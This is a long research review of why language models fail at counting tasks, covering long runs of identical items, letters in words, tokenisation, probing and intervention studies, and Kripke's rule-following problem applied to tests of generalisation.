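Dai and Fan also read 697 reasoning texts that ended in wrong answers. In 434 of them, the final number didn't follow from the visible reasoning. In another large set of cases, the model copied out the row or wrote a numbered list, then reported where its list stopped. Of these, 125 stopped at a round number and 96 continued past the true end of the row. One model counted to 1,000 before writing that it had only been simulating a count.

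Correct answers didn't always come from the written steps. One model stopped its tally at 93, then answered 198, which was correct. Some companies show only a summary of a model's reasoning, so the model may have written the missing steps in text that wasn't shown.

### What running code would change

A short program can count a row of any practical length because it adds one for each item. The capacities describe what models can count by themselves, so a chatbot that can run code could do much better. But if the model retypes the row for the program, it may make a mistake, and the count could then be wrong.

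Dai and Fan checked this by having two models copy the row into a tool without counting it. Gemini 3.7 Flash copied rows exactly up to 420 items, then began leaving out blocks of 50 to 200. Claude Sonnet 5 copied rows exactly up to 448 items, then began repeating some. A program given one of these faulty copies would count it accurately but return the wrong total for the original row. The program can avoid this problem by reading the original text directly.

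The copying test also makes it harder to explain why notes fail. Claude Sonnet 5 could copy 448 identical items without losing its place, about five times as many as it could count. If it could number each item as it copied, it should be able to count several hundred. But the numbered lists in the reasoning texts often ended in the wrong place, so writing numbers may interfere with whatever keeps an ordinary copy aligned with the prompt.

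### The count inside the model

Dai and Fan trained probes on six open-weight models with 20 billion to 120 billion parameters to test whether the models still represent the count internally when they answer wrongly. For counts below each model's capacity, probes on the early layers gave the exact count 69% to 96% of the time, and probes on the last layer were less accurate.

An accurate probe reading should rise by one for each extra item. Just past the boundary, the reading from the earliest layer tested still rose by 0.3 to 0.5 per item in five models and by 0.06 in the sixth. In the last layer, the reading fell as the row got longer in all six. The early layers therefore still contain some information about the row's length, but it doesn't reach the answer in a usable form. Passing this information on to the output would not restore exact counting, because no probe gave the exact count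 more than 11% of the time beyond the boundary.

A probe can find information that the model never uses, so the researchers also changed the internal activity directly. They copied the activity at the last eight to twelve items of one row into a row of a different length, then added a few more items. If the copied activity carries a count of 30 and five items follow, the model should answer 35, even if the row in its prompt has a different length. This prediction was exactly right in 10 of 13 cases for gpt-oss-20b, 9 of 20 for Gemma 4 26B and 7 of 18 for gpt-oss-120b. These models seem to pass a running count along the row, at least over the lengths they can handle.

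Hasani, Izadi and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Counting Mechanisms in Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, had already described an internal counter that updates with each repeated item. They found that single tokens carry information about the count so far, which can be transferred to another context, and that models rely on separators as a shortcut for keeping track of items. Dai and Fan's encoding results fit this reliance on separators. Replacing commas with spaces lowered capacity in 15 of their 16 models, including all six open-weight ones, even though it also halved the number of tokens per item in those six.

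*Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (Venkatesh, 2026) traced a counting error through small Llama and Qwen models. The prompt repeated the word "apple" ten times, separated by spaces. Llama 3.2 1B answered 8, Llama 3.2 3B answered 14 and Qwen2.5 1.5B answered 8, while two larger Qwen models answered correctly. Probes recovered the number of words almost perfectly from most layers, even in the models that answered incorrectly. In those models, a feed-forward block about 85% to 93% of the way through the network determined the wrong answer.

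Results from Llama 3.2 1B don't support Venkatesh's conclusion that the block overwrites a correct count. The highest-scoring number just before the block was 12 for every row of eight to fifteen words, so the block replaced one fixed answer with another. Switching the block off didn't produce a correct answer at any length tested. As in list counting, the probe may also have been detecting position rather than count.

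In another test, Venkatesh replaced the fifth "apple" with "banana", and Qwen2.5 3B still answered 10 instead of 9. The model may have been measuring the length of the list rather than counting apples.

The error also depended on format. Separating the words with commas, line breaks or vertical bars corrected Llama 3.2 3B's answer but not the 1B model's. These results come from single prompts, so they are better evidence that such a block can cause an error than that it usually does.

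### Three explanations of the limit

One possibility is that training gave the models too little practice with rows past that length. The transformers that Chang and Bisk trained from scratch failed on counts larger than those in their training data. *Unveiling the Visual Counting Bottleneck in Vision-Language Models* reports a similar failure with images of Go boards. Models answered incorrectly when they had to count beyond their training range, although probes could still read the quantity. A limited training range is therefore possible even if probes can read the count past the boundary.

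Dai and Fan did not measure training frequency, so their study can't show whether this is the cause. The frequency of the answer alone can't explain the results, because round numbers are far more common in text than their neighbours, yet Claude Fable 5 was almost always right at every length up to 317. If training sets the limit, it is probably through practice at counting rather than familiarity with the numbers. Practice from ordinary text would not easily explain the sharp drop, because long rows should become rarer gradually there. Counting exercises that stop at a fixed size could produce it, but there is no evidence that these models trained on any.

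Barbero and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers need glasses!*, attribute errors in counting and copying to the averaging in attention. As n grows, this averaging makes the internal representations of n items and n + 1 items too similar for the model to tell apart. This would help explain why the signal in the early layers weakens, why copying also fails and why rows without commas are harder to count.

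Gradual blurring doesn't explain why mixed rows are even harder. When Dai and Fan scattered the target item among others, the six open-weight models they tested were right only 10% to 48% of the time, at counts they handled well in uniform rows. Gradual blurring also doesn't explain how Gemini could undercount by exactly 100 and still get the last digit right.

*Counting as a Minimal Probe of Language Model Reliability* (Dai and Fan, draft, May 2026) proposed that models have a finite set of count-like internal states and use them up, like someone counting on their fingers. This fits the sudden collapse, but it partly restates the result, because any system that can tell 50 counts apart must have at least 50 distinguishable states, whatever limits their number. To explain Claude Sonnet 5's results, the set would also have to be smaller for section signs than for commas, so it could not be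 fixed.

If other tasks draw on the same states, a second task should lower the capacity for counting, which makes the idea easier to test. In the later study, single scans seemed to confirm this. Capacity fell by 36% in Gemini 3.7 Flash and 28% in Claude Sonnet 5 when the models also had to apply a rule to a row of digits. When Dai and Fan repeated each scan five times, neither drop was larger than the one caused by harmless extra text.

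Following a chain of links reduced Claude Sonnet 5's capacity to 67% of its usual value in all five scans, but had no clear effect on Gemini. A task with a grid of digits lowered Gemini's capacity to 81%, but this was not clearly different from the effect of extra text of similar length. Two tasks can also interfere without sharing a fixed supply of states, so even the Claude Sonnet 5 result only weakly supports the idea of a shared supply.

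## Counting letters inside a word

In 2024, counting the r's in "strawberry" became the best-known example of language models failing at something easy. The correct answer is three, but many models answered two. GPT-J multiplied rare numbers less accurately than common ones, but the rarity of a word does not seem to explain why models miscount its letters. As Yank-Jacobs (2026) points out in *Why AI can solve hard math problems but can't count*, "strawberry" is a very common word. A test on 10,000 words found almost no link between how common a word is and whether models miscount its letters.

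### How tokens hide spelling

The tokenizer for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, splits "strawberry" into the three tokens `st`, `raw` and `berry`. The model receives each token as an entry number in its vocabulary, and that number doesn't show that `raw` contains one r and `berry` contains two. To count the r's correctly from the tokens, the model must have learned how many each one contains, and it must add 0 + 1 + 2.

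The split also varies. GPT-4's tokenizer splits "strawberry" into `str`, `aw` and `berry`, so the count of r's becomes 1 + 0 + 2. *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (Rabe, Clymo and Dong, 2026) shows that a capital letter, a leading space or a punctuation mark can change the split again. The variants it lists use 22 different tokens, and a model has to learn the spelling of each.

Models do learn much of this. In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) trained probes on 16 open-weight models. The probes could identify a word's first letter, last letter and most frequent letter from the model's activity at that word, even when the sentence contained no question about spelling. About 70% of this information was already in the token embeddings.

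Models still make some errors because tokens hide the spelling of words. Rabe and colleagues trained two versions of a small model on the same text in the same order, but in one version they added information about each token's letters to its embedding. This raised accuracy at counting a given letter from 12.6% to only 27.4%. *One Byte, One Token* (2026) converted a 27-billion-parameter model to read bytes, which for English text means single letters. The converted model was better at telling whether a word contains a letter (94.0%, up from 83.8%) and at deleting one (82.8%, up from 67.5%).

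Xu and Ma (2024), in *LLM The Genius Paradox*, gave existing models the word as single-letter tokens, but the models' letter counting did not improve. Splitting a word into letters is therefore not enough to make a trained model count them. These models had learned from text in longer tokens, however, so tokenisation may still have done harm during training.

### Eight models and 10,000 words

In *Why Do Large Language Models (LLMs) Struggle to Count Letters?*, Fu, Ferrando and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and six open-weight models from Meta, Mistral and Google. The models had to report how many times each letter occurred in a word, and a word was marked wrong if any count was wrong. The prompt included a worked example, "strawberry", with its three r's. GPT-4o got 17% of the words wrong, and most of the models got more than half wrong.

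The researchers then correlated the errors with properties of the words. They took word frequencies from a public collection of a trillion words of web text, because most of the models' training data was not available. The table gives the lowest and highest correlation among the eight models.

| Property of the word | Correlation with errors |
|---|---|
| Frequency of the word | −0.05 to 0.02 |
| Average frequency of its tokens | −0.15 to −0.08 |
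| Number of tokens | 0.14 to 0.30 |
| Number of letters | 0.40 to 0.59 |
| Number of letters minus number of different letters | 0.45 to 0.72 |

The last row measures repetition. "Strawberry" has ten letters but only eight different ones, so its value is 2. Repetition was the best predictor of errors for every model, while word frequency barely predicted them.

The words tested were a random sample from a list of about 333,000, so only about 30 of them would be among the thousand most common. The correlation with frequency therefore mostly reflects differences between rare words and even rarer ones, and it is weak evidence about whether the most familiar words are easier.

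Most of the models made more errors on common letters than on rare ones, the opposite of what would be expected if familiarity with a letter helped. This is probably because common letters are more often repeated within a word.

The models seldom reported letters that weren't in the word, so they could usually identify which letters it contained. When a letter occurred two or three times, most wrong counts were too low.

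### Answering "one" for every letter

A model would produce most of this pattern if it could tell which letters a word contains and simply reported one of each. In "strawberry", this shortcut would give the right count for seven of the eight different letters and the wrong count only for r. The model would undercount every repeated letter and make no other errors, regardless of how common the word is.

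The claim that models do this is an interpretation. Fu, Ferrando and colleagues list a similar idea among three possible causes. Most letters occur once or not at all in a word, so models may favour the counts that were most common in training. This would still be a frequency effect, but one that depends on how common the answer is, as with GPT-4's preference for 30 over 29. The other two possibilities are that models don't detect both r's in a token like `berry`, or that they can't add up the counts from several tokens.

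The shortcut can't explain every error. Models sometimes gave counts above one for letters that occurred only once, and the famous wrong answer for "strawberry" was two. A model would get two by counting the tokens that contain an r, whether it used GPT-4's split or GPT-4o's. But a model that followed this rule would make more errors on letters that occur twice in the same token than on letters that occur in two different tokens. Fu, Ferrando and colleagues compared these cases and found similar error rates.

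*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (Datta, Marreddy and colleagues, 2026) gives clearer evidence because "one" is usually the wrong answer in its test. The correct answers to its 10,000 questions are 1, 2 and 3 equally often, so always answering 1 would score 33%. Qwen 2.5, Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models with two to nine billion parameters scored close to that. The Qwen and Gemma models mostly answered 1 whatever the true count, while the Llama models spread their answers about evenly. Datta and colleagues suggest that the preference for 1 comes from natural text, where single occurrences are most common, but they did not check the training data.

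Ordinary words can hide this behaviour. In *CharBench* (2025), Uzan and Pinter asked seven models to count a letter in words of four to ten characters, and average accuracy was 77%. Accuracy fell as the true count rose (a correlation of −0.31) but hardly depended on the number of tokens (−0.05). Mistral-7B scored 71.7%, ten points more than Llama 3.3 70B, which is ten times larger. Mistral's accuracy was also the most strongly correlated with the true count (−0.53). If most of the letters in the questions occurred once, a model that leaned towards answering 1 would get a similar result without counting.

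### A count that doesn't reach the answer

Datta and colleagues also used probes to look for the correct count inside the models. Probes at the last token of the word recovered it with over 80% accuracy in most layers. Accuracy was lower at the end of the prompt, where the model chooses its answer, though they compared the two positions only in Qwen 2.5 3B. The probes could also recover the count when the model answered wrongly, much as in list counting and long runs of identical items.

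To see where the answer went wrong, the researchers applied the model's final matrix to its activity at earlier layers, which gives an estimate of the answer the model would have chosen at each layer. In Qwen 2.5 3B, the final layer raised the probability of the model's usual answer, 1, by about 30% on average. The corresponding increase in Llama 3.2 3B was about 7%. Larger models and chat versions showed similar late changes.

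These averages include only questions that the models got wrong. On those questions the wrong answer has to be ahead by the end, so a rise somewhere in the network was guaranteed, and only its lateness is informative. An intervention gives some further support. The researchers copied the activity of one attention head in Qwen's final layer from a prompt where the model favoured the right answer into a prompt with a different word or letter. This pushed the model away from that answer instead of towards it.

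### A shortcut in the researchers' own test

Datta and colleagues ran no control tasks for their probes. They argued that a probe can't have memorised the answers for words that were not in its training set. That is true, but a probe can also succeed on new words by using something that only correlates with the count.

Acharya and colleagues found this problem in their own first test. They asked 16 models, with 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters, how often a letter occurred in words of three to nine letters, and trained probes to read the count from the models' activity just before the answer. They sampled words so that high counts were well represented, but a letter can occur three times only in a fairly long word, so word length predicted the count. Guessing from length alone was right 43.9% of the time, compared with 31.1% for always giving the most common answer.

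The researchers noticed this because they had set a demanding baseline. They trained simple predictors on only the question's surface features, such as the word's length, its set of letters and the letter to be counted, and used the best predictor's accuracy as the baseline. That accuracy was 67.6%, and the probes beat it in only two of the 16 models. A probe with 60% accuracy would have looked impressive next to 31.1%, although surface features alone could explain its score.

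Their first correction used equal numbers of questions for every combination of word length and count. Length no longer helped, but the baseline was still 61%, because two other shortcuts remained:

- **The letter in the question.** About half of the questions with the answer 3 asked about e. Knowing only the letter gave 46% accuracy.
- **The amount of repetition.** If a word has no repeated letters, the answer must be 1. Knowing only how many letters were repeats gave 59%.

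The final version used only words of six to nine letters in which the number of letters exceeded the number of different letters by exactly two. For each word length, the researchers also restricted the questions to letters that occurred once in some words, twice in others and three times in others, and chose evenly among them. These three words show why the old shortcuts stop working:

| Word | Letters | Different letters | Number of e's |
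|---|---|---|---|
| puppet | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| letter | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| eleven | 6 | 4 | 3 |

Every row has the same length, amount of repetition and letter in the question, but a different answer. In the corrected test, predicting the answer from any one of these three features worked no better than always giving the most common answer. The set of letters in a word still helped somewhat, giving a baseline of 40.4%. With three solved examples in the prompt (three-shot), probes beat this baseline in 14 of the 16 models, by up to 26 percentage points. With no examples, they beat it in all 16.

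The models' activity therefore contains information about letter counts that these shortcuts can't provide. But about half of the probes' advantage over the baseline remained when the prompt mentioned the word and the letter without asking for a count, so not all of this information comes from counting in response to the question. The probes were about ten points more accurate than the models' own answers, but they learned from hundreds of labelled examples, while the models were given three.

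Datta and colleagues chose up to 1,000 words for each count of each letter, so words with higher counts probably also tended to be longer. Some of their probes' accuracy may therefore come from word length. This problem doesn't affect their evidence about the final layers, which doesn't depend on probes.

### Newer models, with and without reasoning

When a model spells a word out, each letter gets its own token, and the model can write a running count beside each one. Reasoning rarely helped with long rows of identical letters, but a word is short enough for a model to copy without losing track of its position. In Xu and Ma's tests, GPT-4o counted a given letter correctly in 82.4% of words when it answered directly, and got all the counting tasks right when it reasoned first.

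*SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open-weight models with 2 billion to 32 billion parameters on a slightly different task, counting all the letters in a word. Without reasoning, accuracy fell from 97.7% for single-token words to 46.2% for words of six or more tokens. With reasoning, it fell from 100% to 75%. The results with and without reasoning come from different sets of models, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference. Words with more tokens are also usually longer, which makes their letters harder to count however the tokeniser splits them.

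Larni and colleagues also tested random strings of the same lengths as the English words, to separate the effect of familiarity from that of tokenisation. Across their six letter-based tasks, the random strings were easier in 23 of the 25 comparisons that showed a clear difference. Unfamiliar strings split into shorter tokens, which leaves more of their spelling visible. The result therefore supports a role for tokenisation, and it is the opposite of what a word-frequency explanation predicts.

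Turning on a model's reasoning had mixed effects. It made almost no difference on tasks that Gemma 4 31B already did nearly perfectly, and it lowered Qwen3.6-27B's accuracy at recognising palindromes from 95.2% to 88.6%. The hardest task was extracting the text between two numbered character positions in a long document, which the best model did correctly only 6.75% of the time. The English documents averaged more than 2,000 characters, several times the longest row of identical items that any model could count reliably.

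The "strawberry" question is now so famous that models may have learned the answer, so a correct reply no longer shows that a model can count. In April 2026, ChatGPT's official account announced that the chatbot could now count the r's in "strawberry". *ChatGPT just announced it can finally pass…* (2026), a TechRadar article, reports a test in which GPT-5.5 answered "strawberry" correctly but found only two r's in "cranberry", which also has three. The reporter suspected a fix for specific cases, but one wrong answer is weak evidence for that.

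Misspelled versions also suggest that some models recall the answer instead of counting. In a thread on Google's developer forum, *How many rs in strawberrry*, a user added a fourth r and reported that several Gemini 2.0 models still answered three. One corrected the spelling in its reply without comment, so it may have treated the extra r as a typing error. If these models learned the answer from the many discussions of the question, training frequency would explain why they get "strawberry" right, but it doesn't explain why earlier models got it wrong.

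## How to tell a memorised shortcut from a general rule

If a fourth r is added to "strawberry", the correct count becomes four, but a model that has memorised the usual answer would still answer three. Most of the tests in the seven cases similarly use inputs for which a general rule and a shortcut would give different answers. No single test separates the rule from every shortcut, and most results have at least one other possible explanation.

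| Test | What a general rule predicts | What a shortcut predicts | What else could produce the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extend the range | Right answers beyond the training range | Failure beyond the sizes it covers | Untrained positions, limited memory or precision |
| Vary frequency at the same magnitude | No difference | Higher accuracy for common answers | Common numbers are often round |
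| Change the symbols | Same accuracy | Lower accuracy on unfamiliar symbols | Different tokens, or items that are harder to tell apart |
| Examine the errors | Slips at particular steps, such as a missed carry | Favourite answers, or answers to similar problems | A partial rule that gets one digit right |
| Compare accuracy with corpus counts | No link once magnitude is held constant | Higher accuracy for common quantities | The wrong corpus, or too few errors to compare |
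| Read and alter internal states | Changing the running count changes the answer to match | Separate parts for separate cases | A probe that detects position or length |
| Retrain on a changed distribution | Same accuracy, if the data still teach the rule | Errors move to whatever is now rare | Training may produce a different rule |

Testing a model on longer inputs than it saw in training is the most direct way to check for a general rule, but it can miss shortcuts that involve counting, such as checking only that a string has as many closing brackets as opening ones. Longer inputs help only if the suspected shortcut stops working at some size.

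A model may fail on long inputs because of how it has to write the answer. In *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models*, Dai and Fan tested this by asking models to count long runs of identical items and give the total in English words instead of digits. In the seven model configurations that followed the instruction, counting capacity was 0.80 to 1.28 times its usual value, with a median of 1.00. Writing the total in digits was therefore not what limited these models.

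A probe may detect a count that the model never uses. In the six open-weight models that Dai and Fan probed, changing the readable count at the last position of the prompt almost never changed the answer, but shifting the same signal across the positions of the items, around the middle layers, changed it in three of the models. A probe reading is good evidence of a counter only when intervening on the signal in this way changes the answer.

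Retraining can show that training frequency causes an error, but it doesn't by itself show whether the model has memorised a table or learned a rule. Adding longer examples gives a table more entries, but it also pushes an imprecise counter towards more exact steps. Accuracy improves in both cases, so the retrained model also needs to be tested on examples longer than those in its new training set.

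### Which tests researchers ran in each case

| Case | Range | Frequency at same magnitude | Symbols | Errors | Corpus counts | Internal states | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brackets | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
| Strings of a's and b's | Yes | No | No | Yes | By design | Yes | Yes |
| Transformers trained to count | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | By design | Partly | Yes |
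| Items in a list | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Arithmetic | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Long runs of identical items | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Letters in a word | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

"By design" means the researchers generated the training data and so controlled the frequencies. "Partly" means the test was small or measured something slightly different. In arithmetic, for example, the comparison between numbers of nearly equal size relies largely on one pair, 24 and 23. The retraining experiment measured how a model represents numbers rather than how well it calculates.

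The "frequency" and "retraining" columns matter most for the claim that rare quantities cause errors, and they have the most gaps. Only list counting has a matched comparison between many common answers and their neighbours. The retraining experiments that measured accuracy all used small networks. None of the seven cases includes an experiment that changed how often a quantity occurs in a large commercial model's training data and then tested whether the model counted that quantity better.

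### A worked diagnosis

Suppose a model counts the items in lists of common words, with 100 lists at each length. It gets 95 of the 30-item lists right, 40 of the 29-item lists, 40 of the 31-item lists and 5 of the 70-item lists. These figures are invented, but GPT-4 shows a similar spike at 30.

The model's 95% on lists of 30 needs more explanation than its 5% on lists of 70. If a counter has a constant chance of error at each item and scores 40% on lists of 29, that chance is about 3.1%, because 0.969²⁹ ≈ 0.40. It should then score 39% at 30, 38% at 31 and 11% at 70. The model's 5% at 70 is only a little below this prediction, but its 95% at 30 is far above it. Starting from the 95% at 30 would instead give an error chance of 0.17% per item and a prediction of 89% at 70, which makes the model's 5% look like a collapse.

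The easiest next step is to read the wrong answers. Suppose that "30" accounts for 55 of the 60 wrong answers at 29 and 55 of the 60 at 31. The model then output "30" for 205 of these 300 lists and was right for 95 of those 205, or 46%, so its high score at 30 is weak evidence of counting.

It also helps to ask the model for one more than the number of items. The right answer for a list of 29 is then 30, so if the model tends to write "30", the spike should move from lists of 30 to lists of 29. The table shows how this and other results would change the conclusion.

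| Test | Possible result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Read the wrong answers at 29 and 31 | Mostly "30" | The model favours 30 as an answer |
| | Spread over many numbers | Check whether the lists of 30 differ in some other way |
| Ask for one more than the count | The spike moves to lists of 29 | The preference affects the final answer |
| | The spike stays at lists of 30 | The cause comes before the final answer |
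| Compare 24 with 22 and 26 | 24 is clearly better | Frequency matters even without roundness |
| | No difference | Roundness, or something specific to 30, is more likely |
| Add filler to lists of 29 and 31 until they are as long as lists of 70 | Accuracy stays near 40% | Length of text doesn't explain the failure at 70 |
| | Accuracy falls to about 5% | Length or position may explain it |
| Have the model number the items in lists of 70 | Accuracy rises to 98% | The model has a procedure but doesn't use it when answering directly |
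| | Accuracy stays at 5% | Check whether it can copy the list |

Lists of length 69 and 71 are also worth testing. The number 70 is also round, so a general bias towards round numbers should make the model more accurate at 70 than at 69 or 71. With scores this low, 100 lists per length are too few, because reliably telling a true rate of 5% from one of 1% takes nearly 300.

Suppose the wrong answers are mostly "30", the spike moves, and numbering the items raises accuracy at 70 items to 98%. The best conclusion is then that the model only roughly estimates the total when it answers at once, though its bias towards 30 hides this at one length. It also has a counting procedure that works up to at least 70 items when it writes out the steps. If numbering fails but copying works, the evidence for any counting procedure at 70 items is much weaker.

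None of these results would show where the preference for 30 came from. With an open-weight model, researchers could continue training one copy on text that mentions 29 far more often but includes no counting, and another on exercises in counting 29 items. A new spike at 29 in the first copy would suggest that the frequency of the number itself was responsible, while an improvement only in the second would suggest that practice at counting was. If either copy improved at 29, they would still need to test it on lengths left out of the new training to see whether it had learned anything more general.

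### Kripke's quus

No finite set of right answers can prove that a model follows a rule for every size. The standard illustration comes from the philosopher Saul Kripke, who developed it in 1982 from the work of Ludwig Wittgenstein. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic replies that the right answer is 5, because by "plus" you have always meant "quus":

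x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57

x quus y = 5, otherwise

Every sum you have ever done fits both functions. Saying that you meant to apply the same function as before doesn't settle the question, because the dispute is about which function that was. Kripke writes, "I gave myself only a finite number of examples" (quoted in Sider's *Kripke on Wittgenstein*).

The same problem affects tests of counting. A model that is right on every list of up to 100 items might be following a rule that changes at 101. If the model is also right on lists of 101 items, the rule might still change at 102.

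Passing more tests can still make such rules less likely, but by an amount that depends on what seemed plausible beforehand. Suppose you think a model is equally likely to count correctly at every size or to fail from some size onwards. If that size is equally likely to be any number from 1 to 1,000, correct answers at every size up to 900 cut the probability of eventual failure from 50% to about 9%. If it is equally likely to be any number up to a million, the same results leave the probability at almost exactly 50%.

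According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022), Kripke's sceptic argues that even if you knew everything about your past behaviour and your own mind, nothing would make it true that you meant plus. That is a problem about meaning. For a neural network, we can ask a narrower question: what would it output for a given input? Its weights and the way it runs determine the answer, even if nobody has tried that input. The people who set the task decide which outputs count as correct.

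In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply Kripke's argument to language models. They point out that success on harder test inputs only adds more finite cases, so it can't establish a rule by itself. They also conclude that we shouldn't expect models to learn rules from finite examples. This doesn't follow, because the argument shows that the examples allow many continuations, but not which one training will find. Papazov and colleagues' network learned from sums of at most three digits and went on to add numbers of 5,000 digits.

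### Simplicity, mechanism and intervention

The obvious reply to the sceptic is that quus is a strange function, because it needs a special clause for large numbers, while plus does the same thing every time. The philosopher David Lewis defended this reply, writing that "quadding is worse by a disjunction". He argued that adding is a more natural way of going on as before, and that this is partly why people mean adding by "plus".

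The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports several objections. Paul Boghossian sees no obvious notion of naturalness that applies to both physical properties and mathematical functions. Another objection is that people know what they mean by "plus" without working out which hypothesis about themselves is simplest. The lecture notes *The paradox and the solution* (2020) explain Kripke's own objection, that simplicity can only help us choose between hypotheses about something real. Physicists can prefer the simpler theory of electrons because electrons exist, but the sceptic denies that there are any facts about meaning.

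These objections matter less for a network, because there is a fact about how it computes its answers, so simplicity can serve as evidence, as it does in physics. But simplicity has to be measured for the network, and a rule that is simple for a person may not be simple for a network. "An even number of a's, up to 64" is short in English, but in the simpler versions of C-RASP, the programming language that models transformers, the program for it gets longer as the limit rises. A preference for simple solutions could therefore lead a transformer away from the rule that a person finds obvious.

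Studying how a network works can rule out shortcuts that tests of its outputs might miss. A network that computed quus would need some part that responds when a number reaches 57. If researchers understood the whole network and found only a counter that adds one for each item, they could rule out a change at 57 or any other size without testing each one. Lan, Geyer and colleagues did this for some of their small networks by proving them correct on aⁿbⁿ for every n.

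Nobody has a complete account of this kind for a large language model, so researchers have to rely more on interventions. When Dai and Fan copied internal activity from one row of items into another, three models often gave answers that continued from the copied count. We wouldn't expect this if the models were looking up complete lists in a table. The result covers only the lengths tested, but an explanation that correctly predicts the results of interventions deserves more confidence than one that only fits past answers.

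### Having a rule and carrying it out

People can lose count and still know how to count. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two problems for any theory that defines the rule someone follows by the answers they tend to give. First, most numbers are too large for anyone to add within a lifetime, so a person's actual answers fit plus and many versions of quus equally well. Second, people make systematic mistakes. Someone who forgets to carry may answer 28 to 19 + 19. If their answers defined their rule, they would be correctly following a rule without carrying.

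Simon Blackburn answers the problem of finiteness by comparing people with glass. A glass on Earth would break if someone struck it on Alpha Centauri, even though it will never get there. Similarly, a person might be disposed to give the right sum for a number they can never reach. Boghossian replies that the glass could be on Alpha Centauri without changing, while a person would need an impossibly large brain to do the sum, so we learn little about the person from what someone with such a brain would do.

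Researchers can enlarge the memory of some networks to test whether its size limits them. He and Wu trained a network on short sequences, and it could reverse far longer ones once it had larger counters. Its procedure was therefore general, and the size of its memory had set the limit. An ordinary language model has no separate counter to enlarge, so it is much harder to tell whether its procedure or its memory limits it.

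Barman and colleagues suggest telling the two apart by how accuracy declines as inputs get larger. A model that has learned the rule should keep working or get gradually worse as memory and precision run short, while a sudden collapse suggests it learned patterns tied to the training range. In their addition experiments, models were almost perfect on numbers of the lengths they had trained on and collapsed on longer ones. They tried six remedies from earlier research. Many extended the range of lengths the models could handle, some of them a long way, but accuracy still collapsed beyond that range.

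A sudden collapse in accuracy is weaker evidence of a memorised shortcut than it seems, because a sound procedure can also fail abruptly. An eight-bit counter, which can hold the numbers from 0 to 255, counts perfectly to 255 and then returns to 0. The cause can be identified from its errors, which are all multiples of 256. A gradual decline isn't decisive evidence of a general rule either, because a collection of learned patterns could also get worse gradually if it covered fewer and fewer inputs as they got longer.

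*Instruction Capacity* (2026) gives evidence that following rules has more than one limit. When models had to replace words in a text according to a set of rules, their output sometimes broke down completely. The chance of this depended on the length of the text and the share of words to replace, but not on the number of rules. The odds of a breakdown grew with about the 3.5th power of length, so doubling the length multiplied them by about 11. If each line had carried the same small, independent risk, doubling the length would have only roughly doubled the odds. Longer tasks can therefore cause many more failures of execution, even with the same number of rules.

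It can help to test separately whether a model can find a rule and whether it can apply it. Barman and colleagues paired 214 school mathematics problems with new versions that had the same structure but a different story and different numbers. They asked models to write the general formula for a problem and then apply it to the new numbers. A model that writes the right formula but miscalculates has a different weakness from one that never finds the formula. However, stating a rule correctly doesn't show that a model uses it when answering directly, since a model can describe long multiplication and still write the wrong product.

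If every wrong answer can be blamed on faulty execution, no result could show that a model lacks the rule. Anywho blames execution should therefore say what limits the model and predict what will happen when that limit changes. For example, if the limit is memory, writing down intermediate results should help. If it doesn't, that is evidence against the memory explanation.

### Rules and exceptions in one network

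A network can also learn a general rule and memorise individual answers, just as people learn that English verbs form the past tense with "-ed" and remember that "go" becomes "went". Farné, Boncoraglio and Zdeborová (2026), in *The Rules-and-Facts Model for Simultaneous Generalization and Memorization in Neural Networks*, study the simplest version of this mixture that they can analyse mathematically.

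Each training example is a list of d random numbers with a label of +1 or −1. For most examples, a hidden rule sets the label to the sign of a weighted sum of the numbers. The remaining fraction ε are "facts" with random labels, which a network can only memorise. To succeed, a network must apply the rule to new examples and reproduce the random labels of the facts.

A linear classifier, which itself takes one weighted sum, can't do both well. The closer its weights are to the hidden rule, the worse it does on labels that have nothing to do with the rule. More flexible models can avoid much of this conflict. Farné and colleagues analyse kernel methods, which judge a new input by its similarity to the training examples. If ρ is the similarity between two inputs, one simple kernel is

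K(ρ) = aρ + bρ²

where a and b are positive constants. In high dimensions, a new input is nearly unrelated to every training example, so ρ is close to 0 and the squared term almost disappears. The linear term then applies the rule. When a training example comes back, its similarity to itself is 1, so the squared term is large and can supply the memorised label.

With the right balance between a and b, one form of this method remembers every random label and still applies the rule as well as it can at any balance. When 10% of the labels were random and there were about 2.2 examples per dimension, its error on new examples was 20.8%, against 20.1% for the best possible method. With more data, it falls further behind the best possible method, because its error shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples, while the lowest possible error shrinks in proportion to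 one over the number of examples. The method's error shrinks at the same rate in versions that don't remember the random labels, so memorising isn't the cause.

Farné and colleagues also trained image networks to tell cats from dogs, using 6,144 images, 1,228 of which were cars with random labels. They then fitted a simple classifier to the features that each network had learned. With features from a four-layer network, the classifier best at telling cats from dogs in new images also gave every car its assigned label. With a two-layer network, there was still some conflict between classifying new images well and memorising the car labels. The experiment doesn't show that the extra layers caused this difference.

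A model that has memorised some answers may therefore still have a general rule. It may remember 12 × 12 and work out 87 × 93, as many people do. When labels are random, they conflict with the rule about half the time, so researchers can see whether the network is using memory or the rule. This is harder to see with counting, because a memorised count of three agrees with a calculated one. To separate them, researchers could give random counts to a small share of the short lists in a training set, then check whether the network returned those counts for the altered lists and still counted new, longer lists correctly.

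### Tasks absent from the training data

Researchers can make memorisation much less likely by testing a model on an invented task. In *LLMs are not stochastic parrots*, Zimmerman, Beauregard and colleagues (2026) described invented languages to GPT-4o, OLMo, a Llama model and a Qwen model, which they ran with and without reasoning. The prompts explained each language's rules but gave no examples of correct output. The paper's title refers to the view that language models only recombine patterns from their training text.

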